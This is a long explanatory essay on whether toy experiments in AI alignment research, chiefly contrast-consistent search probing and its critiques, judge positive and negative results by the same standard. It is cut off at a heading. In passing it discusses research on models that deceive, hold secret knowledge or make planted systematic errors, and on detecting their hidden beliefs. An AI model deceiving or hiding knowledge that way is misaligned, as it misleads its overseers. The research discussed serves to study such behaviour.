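# Toy experiments in AI alignment: are favourable and unfavourable results judged by the same standard?

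## Why alignment methods are tested on stand-ins

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, even when those people cannot check the work themselves. Its experiments seldom take place in the situation that motivates them. Researchers who want to supervise a system that knows more than they do usually test their idea on a smaller system, on made-up data, or on questions whose answers they already know. Such experiments are commonly called "toy" experiments, and it can matter a lot when people choose to use that word.

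In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of answering yes-or-no questions from the internal state of a language model, the kind of program that underlies chatbots. CCS is given no correct answers to learn from. They called the work a proof of concept and used six models of modest size, at a time when the largest had hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) challenged the method with a plainly artificial test. They added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each film review in a dataset, and CCS often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by the reviewer's opinion.

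A defender of CCS can reply that real reviews do not end in "Banana" or "Shed", so the test was a toy and the method may still work where it matters. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that such a drastic feature was unlikely to occur in a real dataset, and went on to build less contrived versions. But the experiments that made CCS look promising were also some way from the real situation, since they too used film reviews, and smaller models. The question is whether artificiality should weigh as heavily against the favourable result as against the unfavourable one.

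### Models, activations, probes and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict missing or upcoming text by adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. To make a prediction, the trained model processes a sentence in stages, called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. These lists are the model's activations. They change with every sentence, while the weights stay fixed after training.

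A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's activations. The simplest kind is p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the list of activations for a text x, θ and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output can serve as a probability. You can picture θ as a direction in the space of activations, with true statements lying further along it than false ones. Training a probe doesn't change the language model, whereas fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, changes its weights and so its behaviour.

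In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on the CCS critique, co-author Varma (2024) explained why one would examine a model's activations instead of just asking it a question. Developers may train a model to perform well without fully understanding how it does so, and they would like another way to tell whether to believe its answers. "Knowledge" is shorthand in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for real-world information encoded in a model's weights, which the model's statements may or may not match.

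Four methods for dealing with such models have drawn both favourable and unfavourable toy results.

Probing for latent knowledge is meant to recover what a model has encoded as true, even when its output is false. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does this without labelled answers by relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

A single number in a network's activations rarely corresponds to a single concept. This may be because networks store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. To separate these features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They hope each entry will match one feature.

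In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers fine-tune a strong model on labels from a weaker model, including the wrong ones, and check whether the strong model outperforms the weaker one. If it does, people might also be able to train systems more capable than themselves.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are. Proponents hope that false claims are easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge settle questions too hard to settle unaided.

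### Why researchers do not test on the real thing

All four methods are meant for AI systems that know things their overseers do not know and cannot readily check. When Burns and colleagues published CCS, hardly any such systems existed to test it on. They described this as a future problem, with human supervision becoming less effective as models move into more complex domains.

Better models remove only part of the difficulty. Suppose a model gives an answer no human can verify, and a probe classifies it as one the model has encoded as false. Nobody can check whether the probe is right, because that requires the correct answer, which the overseers don't have. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth at all for what a model knows, as opposed to what researchers think they know. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*,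 Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared methods for getting accurate answers from models with little or no human labelling. They scored every method against correct labels, and noted that these would not be available for a real task beyond human ability.

Sparse dictionaries face the same problem, since nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* gives this as the reason for using a tiny artificial network. The experimenters choose that network's features, so they can check whether an autoencoder has recovered them.

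Researchers also use stand-ins because they are cheap. In *Position*, a policy paper from the company Martian, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) describe two sets of experiments on transferring safety interventions from small models to larger ones, and put the cost of computing time at under $80. At that price, a researcher can afford to test many ideas that turn out to be wrong.

Stand-ins also give researchers more control. Natural film reviews differ in length, vocabulary, tone and subject all at once, so if a method fails on them, any of these could be the cause. The banana test adds one of two words at random to otherwise unchanged reviews. This can make the test seem artificial, but it also means that a change in the outcome has only one plausible cause.

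### Toys, targets and disanalogies

A toy setting is an experiment that uses a smaller, simpler or artificial situation in place of the target setting, which is the situation where people ultimately want to use the method. A result in a toy setting is a toy positive if it counts for the method and a toy negative if it counts against it. In both cases, people have to infer what would happen in the target setting, and the inference may be wrong if there is a disanalogy, meaning a specific difference between the two settings that could change the result.

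That definition requires a specific disanalogy, and calling an experiment a toy doesn't name one. Canavan and colleagues do name some, arguing that the usual test datasets often contain no feature more salient to the model than truth, hold equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions with a well-defined answer. By contrast, someone trying to detect malicious code has mostly harmless, unlabelled code to work with, and so doesn't know the balance between the two classes. Researchers can build this difference into a dataset and test it.

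A setting can be a toy in at least five ways.

The model may be small or old. RoBERTa, one of the six models in the CCS announcement, dates from 2019, and a method that works on it could depend on something that changes as models grow. Upadhyay and colleagues propose that AI laboratories deliberately build small "analog" models to serve as stand-ins. The laboratories would train each one on the same data as a leading commercial model, give it 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, and release it publicly within one to three months of the original.

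The data may be synthetic. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* replaces text with short lists of numbers that a program draws from a probability table. Each list combines a feature from one pair with a feature from another, much as an object combines a colour with a shape, and the network must store all four features in two dimensions. The post lists four properties of natural language data and states that its own data have only two of them: there are more features than dimensions, and features occur in combination. It omits the other two, that most features are rare and that some are far more common than others.

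Experimenters may plant the feature or behaviour they want to detect. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to hold a piece of knowledge and use it without stating it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likens such models to laboratory mice with induced diseases, on which medical researchers try treatments before testing them on people. As with an induced disease, a planted behaviour may differ from one that develops by itself.

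Some experiments use a weak model in a role that a human would have in the target setting. A small language model is the teacher in weak-to-strong experiments and the judge in some debate experiments. Small models and people may well make different mistakes.

Finally, easy questions may stand in for hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained some of their probes on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on school mathematics problems whose answers they had withheld during training. The school problems stand in for questions that no human can answer.

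These five vary independently, so an experiment can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. For the banana test, Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the version of T5 they reused from the CCS announcement. The reviews were also genuine, and only the extra words were artificial. Burns and colleagues added no stray words, but they used smaller models, and in one test they put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to imitate a situation in which a model's output is unreliable. It is therefore more useful to ask which artificial part of an experiment, if any, could have produced the result than to ask which of the two experiments was the toy.

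### The case for toys and the case for scale

The term "toy model" comes from physics, where it is not an insult. *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, a blog post for AI researchers, describes physicists as trying to balance simplicity and relevance. To understand why a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, for example, a physicist can study a grid of arrows that point up or down and ignore nearly everything else about iron.

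*The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* makes the corresponding argument for neural networks and treats small ones as laboratory instruments. When a small network is trained to compute a logical formula, researchers can sometimes trace its workings exhaustively. They can then see whether it has recovered the natural structure of the task or found a shortcut, and whether separate training runs lead to similar mechanisms. The essay accepts that some phenomena appear only in large models, but denies that this weakens the case for studying small ones.

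Toy problems are also open to people without large budgets, and they let a researcher tackle one part of a difficulty at a time. Researchers can use them to try an immature idea before anyone spends heavily on it, and can discard a solution later if it does not scale. This last argument, that researchers can discard what does not scale, is weaker than it looks because it assumes that somebody will run the larger test. It also covers only the ideas that succeeded on toy problems, since an idea that people drop after a toy failure may never get a larger test.

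Computing costs may push the field further towards small experiments. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* argues that as AI systems automate safety research, computing power will increasingly replace human labour as the scarce resource, making it more attractive to do as much work as possible at very small scale. Upadhyay and colleagues base their proposal on the technical premise that safety methods found on small models transfer reliably to large ones. They estimate that an analog model with 8 billion parameters would cost under $100,000, about 0.1% of the training budget for a leading model. If transfer is that reliable, failures in small models deserve attention as well as successes.

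The case for working at scale rests mostly on the rule of thumb that practice should be as close to the real thing as possible. People who experiment on the largest available models build know-how and infrastructure that they will need later, and they may improve systems already in use. Some lasting solutions may also depend on details of large models' behaviour that toy models would not show. A demonstration on a large model also seems more likely to hold up on a still more capable one. However, with a large model and natural data, many factors act at once, so a success is weaker evidence for the idea behind the method. A common compromise in machine learning is to demonstrate the idea in a simplified model first and then look for the same effect in real data.

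Some of the sharpest criticism of toy experiments comes from researchers who use them. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, calls the common synthetic experiments too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, and notes that they typically use fewer than ten features. It still proposes synthetic data, but on a far larger scale and with features that correlate and form hierarchies, because tests on real language models are too noisy to distinguish one design from a slightly better one. *SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a "controlled lower-bound test" because its data are built to satisfy an assumption that sparse autoencoders rely on, that features correspond to directions in activation space. If a method fails under those conditions, the fact that the experiment was a toy is a poor defence, because in that respect the toy was made easier than a real model.

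## What the symmetric standard says

Under the symmetric standard, anyone who gives a negative result less weight because of a feature of the experiment's setting must also give less weight to positive results that share that feature.

1. Some feature of a toy setting makes results from that setting weak evidence about the target setting.
2. The positive result comes from a setting that has the same feature.
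3. So the positive result is weak evidence too, unless someone can state a reason why the feature would matter in one direction only.

A defender of CCS who dismisses the banana test because it used film reviews must also give less weight to the original successes, since some of those came from film reviews.

A defender who objects to the added "Banana" can discount the banana test without also discounting the earlier successes, because the original reviews had no added words and premise 2 is therefore false for this objection. Whether an objection also counts against the earlier successes depends on which feature of the test the defender objects to.

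Premise 2 failed in a well-known case from physiology. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) recounts how Otto Loewi used frogs to show that a nerve acts on the heart by releasing a chemical. Loewi and others later failed to reproduce the result. Eventually it turned out that the frog heart's sensitivity to the chemical varies with the season, and that Loewi had first used winter frogs while the failed attempts used summer frogs. The original success therefore did not share the feature that explained the failures, and anyone could check the explanation by repeating the experiment on winter frogs. Blaming the frogs would have been an excuse before the seasonal effect was found.

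Premise 3 can also be disputed, because two settings may share a feature that affects only successes or only failures. A simplification that makes a method's task easier, as in *SynthSAEBench*, makes its successes weaker evidence for the method and its failures stronger evidence against it. A handicap that the method would not face in the target has the opposite effect. Either way, the direction of the effect has to be argued for, and saying that the experiment was a toy does not establish it.

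Under a symmetric standard, positive and negative results can still deserve different weight. You learn much more about a bridge if it collapses under a bicycle than if it holds. Nosek and Errington make a similar distinction when they define replication. They count a study as a replication only if a result consistent with the earlier claim would raise confidence in that claim and a contrary result would lower it, but they add that the two changes need not be the same size.

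### Isolated demands for rigor

Scott Alexander described an earlier, informal version of the standard in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). The essay imagines Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. When ranchers catch him, he argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so nobody can own a cow. Yet when he deposits the proceeds in a bank, he expects the banker to give them back. Alexander doesn't object to people who doubt personal identity consistently, but he objects that Heraclitus doubts it only when he wants other people's cows.

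In a second example, closer to research, a "Science Czar" reviews studies of the minimum wage and rejects one favourable study after another. The first has too lax a threshold for statistical significance, the second is only correlational, and the third, an implausibly grand randomized trial, might be a product of publication bias. The Czar then accepts a nonsignificant unfavourable trend in six Ohio restaurants as settling the debate. Each objection is reasonable on its own, so the bias shows only when the rejected studies are compared with the Ohio study.

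Alexander also describes an enthusiast for a new cancer cure who faces twenty studies that found no effect. The enthusiast suggests that the investigators might have randomized badly, chosen an unusual population, or been biased. Any of these problems could equally have occurred in the one study that found an effect.

Accusing someone of this kind of inconsistency does not settle how they should become consistent. Heraclitus could give up either property or stealing, and someone who has been discounting only toy negatives could take those negatives more seriously or take toy positives less seriously. The accusation also does not show that the disfavoured result is any good. *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor*, a later essay on the same theme, discusses the Bates method, a set of exercises that are supposed to improve eyesight. Critics warn that people who use it might drive without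 their glasses, which is a risk for everyone who owns glasses. The essay's author calls such objections unfair but still thinks the method fails, because there is no good evidence that training can change how the eye refracts light. Some toy negatives are likewise poor experiments, even if their critics have been unfair to them.

According to a comment on that essay, isolated demands are easy to spot in politics but much harder in a rigorous field, where accepted findings may have had to meet very similar demands. The general remedy is to apply the same objection to the other side. Alexander mentions a statistical argument for the truth of the Gospels and suggests checking whether it would work equally well for Mormonism. For toy experiments, this means taking the sentence that dismisses the negative result, substituting the positive result, and checking whether the sentence is still true.

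### "Always works" and "can work"

Positive and negative results differ partly because of the logic of the claims they bear on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two examples. Failing to find a unicorn in one place does not refute the existential claim "unicorns exist", because there might be one somewhere else. A single black swan would refute the universal claim "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can conclusively verify it.

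"CCS can pick out truth" is like the claim about unicorns, and a toy positive establishes it only for the setting tested. "CCS always picks out truth" is like the claim about swans, and one toy negative can refute it. *Case Studies*, Levy's survey of how political scientists use single cases, adds two qualifications that also apply to toy experiments. One case can refute a claim that a condition is sufficient for an outcome, but only if measurement error is low, and in a toy negative that error includes the possibility that the researchers tuned the method badly. A small number of cases can also refute a claim that isn't strictly universal, such as "x is nearly always followed by y".

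People most want to know whether a method works in one particular setting, the target. A toy negative shows that the method fails under certain conditions, and a toy positive shows that it works under others. In both cases the target may not have those conditions, so neither result logically implies that the method will work or fail there.

It is easy to change claims during such an argument. After a positive result, people may describe a method as a promising way to supervise advanced AI, but after a negative result, they may defend only the claim that it can work. The negative result doesn't refute this weaker claim, but the claim is of little use to an overseer, who cannot rely on a lie detector merely because it has worked somewhere. If defenders now claim only that the method can work, then the positive result supported only that claim too.

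### The value of a result, in numbers

Probability gives a more exact account of what a toy result is worth. Let h be the probability, before the experiment, that the method works in the target. Let s be the chance of a toy positive if the method works in the target, and f the chance of a toy positive if it does not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

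new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is s/f for a positive result and (1 − s)/(1 − f) for a negative one, since the probabilities of the two results sum to 1. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it provides no evidence.

Now suppose someone regards a negative result from a certain test as worthless. Then (1 − s)/(1 − f) = 1, so 1 − s = 1 − f, and s = f. But in that case s/f = 1 as well, and a positive result from the same test would also have been worthless. The argument also runs in reverse, from a worthless positive to a worthless negative. (It assumes that f is neither 0 nor 1, so that both ratios exist.)

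This result seems to conflict with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, considers two charitable readings of the slogan. The first is that absence of evidence is typically only weak evidence. The second, which Strevens proposes, is that it is typically not objective evidence, because the likelihoods involved are not objective. Both readings fit toy experiments fairly well, since nobody has measured s or f for any of them and people have to guess. But s and f also appear in the ratio for the positive result, so if guesswork is a reason to distrust what a negative result implies, it is equally a reason to distrust what a positive one implies.

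The proof concerns results that provide no evidence at all, but a negative can provide almost none while a positive remains strong evidence. If s = 0.08 and f = 0.01, a positive has a ratio of 8 and a negative has a ratio of about 0.93. Starting from a probability of 30%, the positive would raise it to 77% and the negative would lower it only to about 28%. So a person can consistently treat toy positives as important and toy negatives as almost irrelevant, but only if they expect positives to be very rare. With these numbers, only about 3% of such tests would come out positive. If researchers regularly get positive results from a kind of toy, and are not leaving the failures unpublished, then s and f cannot both be that low.

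### Easy toys and hard toys

A disanalogy can make a toy easier than the target, which raises both s and f, or harder, which lowers both. The table shows an example of each, starting from a 30% probability that the method works in the target.

| | s | f | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy toy | 0.95 | 0.60 | about 40% | about 5% |
| Hard toy | 0.40 | 0.05 | about 77% | about 21% |

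For the first entry, a probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, gives odds of 0.68, which is a probability of about 40%.

Almost any method that works would pass the easy toy experiment, but so would more than half of those that don't. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a method works, while failing it is strong evidence that it doesn't. Most working methods would fail the hard toy experiment, so failing it is only weak evidence against a method. Passing it is strong evidence in favour, because very few methods that don't work would pass.

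These two toys were chosen to be equally informative in one respect. For any toy, the probability of a positive result times the rise in belief it would cause equals the probability of a negative result times the fall it would cause, and both products equal h(1 − h)(s − f). The gap between s and f is 0.35 for both toys, so the product is about 7 percentage points for each. The easy toy gives a positive about 70% of the time, for a rise of 10 points, and a negative about 30% of the time, for a fall of 25. The hard toy gives a positive only about 15% of the time, for a rise of 47 points. In general, the result that is less likely beforehand moves belief further, which is why the direction of the disanalogy determines which result should count for more.

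Political scientists have reached the same conclusion about historical cases. Levy distinguishes a "least likely" case, where a theory has little chance of fitting the facts, from a "most likely" one, where it ought to fit. Success in a least likely case supports the "Sinatra inference", named after the song about New York, that a theory that can make it there can make it anywhere. Failure in a most likely case supports the inverse inference, that the theory will fail elsewhere too. Success where a theory should succeed, or failure where it should fail, does little to change confidence in it. Levy's example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis should have been ideal for the theory that a government acts as a single rational decision-maker, and unpromising for theories about bureaucratic routine and internal politics. The study was so influential because the evidence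 appeared to contradict many predictions of the first theory and to fit the others, a pattern that would have been unsurprising in an ordinary budget dispute.

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, puts numbers on this reasoning. In a "smoking gun" test, the evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if an explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises confidence in the explanation from 40% to 73%, while failing to find it lowers confidence only to 36%. A "hoop" test does the reverse, so failing it lowers confidence a lot and passing it raises confidence only a little. A hard toy resembles a smoking-gun test, and an easy toy resembles a hoop test.

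Bennett also uses the formula to check people's reasoning. Someone whose belief in an explanation rises from 40% to 95% on one piece of evidence must consider that evidence more than 28 times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false, and may not be willing to defend that figure. The same check is useful with toys. Suppose a method fails on the easy toy and its defender replies that even a good method might well have failed, so s should be 0.80 instead of 0.95. The failure then lowers a 30% belief to about 18% instead of 5%. But the new value of s also applies to successes on that toy, so a success now raises the 30% belief to only 36% instead of 40%.

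### What a discount does

People who call an experiment a toy often doubt that its result has any connection with the target, and have no view about whether the experiment was too easy or too hard. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, is about measuring instruments, but its model also fits this kind of doubt.

In their model an instrument tests some consequence of a hypothesis. The consequence has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false. With probability r the instrument is reliable and always reports correctly whether the consequence holds. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the facts are. A toy experiment can take the place of the instrument, with r as the probability that its result has a real connection with the target. Then:

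s = rp + (1 − r)a

f = rq + (1 − r)a

Subtracting gives s − f = r(p − q). Doubt about the toy experiment lowers r, which narrows the gap between s and f and so weakens both positive and negative results as evidence. If r falls to zero, both become worthless, and no value of r makes only the negative result worthless.

The parameter a determines how the loss is divided between the two results. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, h, r and a are all one half, p is three quarters and q is one quarter, and a positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. The following extends their example to negative reports and to extreme values of a, which they exclude but which make the pattern clear.

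| | Probability after a positive | Probability after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt about the toy (r = 1) | 75% | 25% |
| Disconnected toys come out either way (a = ½) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Disconnected toys always come out positive (a = 1) | 58% | 25% |
| Disconnected toys always come out negative (a = 0) | 75% | 42% |

If toys with no connection to the target always give positive results, a negative result keeps its full weight as evidence, because it can only have come from a toy that is connected to the target. By the same reasoning, a positive result keeps its full weight if disconnected toys always give negative results.

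This gives the exception in premise 3 a precise meaning. Someone who wants to discount a negative result but keep the matching positive must assume a low value of a, which means assuming that when a toy of this kind misleads, it does so by making methods fail. That may be true of a particular toy, and they can argue for it by describing what would cause the failure. A general suspicion of toys is only a reason to lower r.

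Bovens and Hartmann also show that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different consequence of a hypothesis, can reduce confidence in that hypothesis. This can happen when the instrument is probably unreliable, tends to give positive reports when it is unreliable, and tests consequences that are improbable even if the hypothesis is true. The second report then makes it more likely that the instrument gives positive reports regardless of the facts, and this outweighs the extra support for the hypothesis. Several successes in similar toy settings may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem, particularly if no method has ever failed there.

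### When the results come from different tests

The proof's main limitation is that it covers a single test and its two possible outcomes. In practice, the positive and negative results usually come from different tests, often run by different researchers. The original CCS experiments and the banana test each have their own values of s and f, and the mathematics doesn't link the two pairs, so a person can consistently believe that the first test was informative and the second was worthless.

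A complaint about a negative result carries over to a positive one only if both experiments have the feature it objects to. If the complaint is that the feature alone disconnects an experiment from the target, then s = f in every test that has the feature, and the results of all those tests are worthless as evidence about the target. If the complaint is only that the feature makes a connection less likely, then r is lower for every such test, but p, q and a may still differ, so the positive and negative results may lose different amounts of weight.

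Even then, the complaint may rest on an assumption about the target. An added "Banana" is an unusually conspicuous distraction, but the usual test datasets, as Canavan and colleagues pointed out, often have no conspicuous distraction at all. So the banana test may be too hard and the usual tests too easy. To dismiss only the banana test on these grounds, one needs evidence that the target is more like the usual datasets, with few conspicuous features for a method to pick out by mistake.

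Nosek and Errington suggest deciding in advance whether a study will count as a test of a claim. They warn that people who decide after seeing the outcome can dismiss failures as "nonreplications" and count successes as proper tests, or do the reverse if they want to discredit the claim. They also accept that an experiment sometimes goes wrong in a way nobody could have identified beforehand, and that it can be hard to tell a principled dismissal from a motivated one. In such cases they recommend replicating the experiment again, which takes little effort when the experiment is a toy.

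They do allow for studies whose failure would not count against the original finding. A "generalizability test" tries a finding under new conditions, and a failure marks, at most, a boundary beyond which the finding does not hold. A defender of CCS could describe the banana test this way, and the original finding about ordinary film reviews can still stand because it is a narrower claim. But if success in the new conditions would have made it more probable that CCS works in the target, then by the proof above, failure must make it less probable. The failure therefore weakens the claim about the target, unless there is some reason to think that the target lies on the favourable side of the boundary.

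## Probing for latent knowledge

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks inside a model for something that satisfies the same logical rules as truth. The hope is that few other features of a text satisfy those rules, so the search should find truth. Critics have attacked both this argument and the experiments that seemed to support it.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS uses two versions of a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", one followed by "Yes" and one followed by "No". One version must be true and the other false, but CCS uses no labels that identify the true one. Burns and colleagues call the two versions a contrast pair, written x⁺ and x⁻. They run the language model on both and record its activations at the end of each text, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

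These activations differ partly because one text is true and the other false, which is the difference the probe is meant to detect. But one text also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could easily pick up on that instead. To prevent this, CCS averages the activations of the "Yes" texts and subtracts that average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. Afterwards, the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

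CCS then trains a probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), on the normalized activations. It has no correct answers to aim at, so it looks for values of θ and b that make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible across all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by giving everything a probability of 0.5, which would be useless. The confidence loss penalizes that, since it is zero only if at least one of the two probabilities is zero. It would not be enough by itself either, because a probe that classified every statement as false would have no confidence loss at all. Some examples:

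| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the first row this gives 0.85, which ought to mean "yes".

However, the losses do not determine whether 0.85 means "yes" or "no", because a perfectly consistent and confident probe remains so when all its answers are reversed. CCS therefore sorts questions into two groups without identifying which group is which. Burns and colleagues scored their probes both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. They also described a way to resolve the ambiguity in principle without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not use it in their evaluations. As a result, the reported accuracy of CCS on a test set could never fall below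 50%, while an ordinary method's could. This scoring makes little difference to a good probe's result but can make a bad probe look better than it is.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They took about 1,000 examples from most datasets, with equal numbers of each answer. They mainly compared their method with "zero-shot" prompting, which is asking the model a question and taking whichever answer the model gives a higher probability. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues also calibrated the zero-shot results by shifting the threshold until half of the answers came out each way.

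CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two methods. These averages leave out T0, one of the six models, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

The improvement varied by model. On T5, CCS beat calibrated prompting 71.5% to 58.8%. Its lead was 5.7 points on GPT-J and about two points on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, but on RoBERTa it did about two points worse. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, so CCS had probably not just learned a quirk of one dataset. Those trained on Amazon product reviews, for example, averaged 71.8% on the other datasets.

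It is less clear that logical consistency was responsible for this. Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods, which take the difference between the activations of the two texts in each pair and look for the most prominent pattern in those differences. Neither method uses the CCS losses, yet they averaged 70.1% and 70.2%, so most of the success seems to come from using contrast pairs.

In the experiment closest to the target setting, misleading prompts put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. If a model imitates the wrong answers while still encoding the right ones, its output will become less accurate but CCS should not. Only UnifiedQA's output became much less accurate. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

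This is what one would hope to see, but it is hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating errors. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA the activations came from. CCS was robust when it used activations from the encoder, which processes the question, but with activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the model's own.

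### What Burns expected from larger models

Burns, the lead author, acknowledged that the experiments did not show that CCS could recover knowledge that humans lack, detect lies by an actively deceptive model, or distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. They did not even show that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, or that future models will represent truth in a simple way when no human knows the answer. Burns thought that a lack of good tests was holding up progress on deception and superhuman knowledge.

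Burns was aiming for a method that works in practice rather than one with a worst-case guarantee, and he still expected something like CCS to scale, mainly because it doesn't use human judgement. A method that learns from human labels will run into trouble when questions become too hard for the labellers, but for CCS a question that humans can answer is not fundamentally different from one they can't. Success on human-level questions might therefore be meaningful evidence about harder ones. Burns also expected truth to be useful for a language model to track, since true text tends to be followed by more true text. He gave a probability of roughly 75% to 80% that more capable models would represent truth much as current ones do, or could easily be modified to do so.

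Researchers would still have to distinguish truth from similar features, such as what a human would say. Burns suspected that there would be only a few such features, and that researchers could find them all and then choose between them. For example, on a question that no human can answer, the feature for what a human would say should be near 50%, while the feature for what the model believes should be closer to 0% or 100%.

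According to the argument, the target would lack human labels, as the original setting did. But Burns also noted that current models, unlike the target, may represent only what a human would say is true. If so, the 2022 probes found human opinion on questions where human opinion is usually right. This possible difference weakens the positive results specifically, because on such questions a probe for human opinion would pass every test that a probe for truth would.

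### The loss, the banana and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues began their critique by proving that a probe can achieve zero CCS loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too.

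A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss (under a slightly corrected version of the formula). Both theorems prove only that such probes exist. A real CCS probe has to be a simple function of the model's activations, so it might not be able to give those answers, and even if it could, training might never find it. CCS could therefore still find truth in practice, but this would have to be because truth is prominent in the activations rather than because it is consistent.

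The banana test was an attempt to make something else more prominent. It is not obvious that this should work, since both texts in a pair end with the same added word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would give both texts the same probability and have a high consistency loss. To get a low loss using the added word, a probe has to give a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and a low probability to the other two combinations. This is the construction in the first theorem, with the added word as h.

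On ordinary film reviews, CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, all classified Chinchilla's activations well. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS 50 times from different random starting points, with erratic results, and a substantial number of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Probes trained on correct labels continued to work well, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

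In the next experiment, a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. However, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when Alice emphatically repeated her view several times.

In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly gave the correct answer. The more natural distraction therefore did less damage, but it affected CCS,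 which is designed around logical consistency, more than PCA and k-means, which don't use it.

In a fourth experiment, on a dataset of common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction and varied only the instructions in the prompt. Chinchilla's probes did poorly with a plain prompt and better with instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic on other models. If a probe detects what the model knows, it is hard to see why instructions to be careful should affect how well it does.

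### Was the critique contrived?

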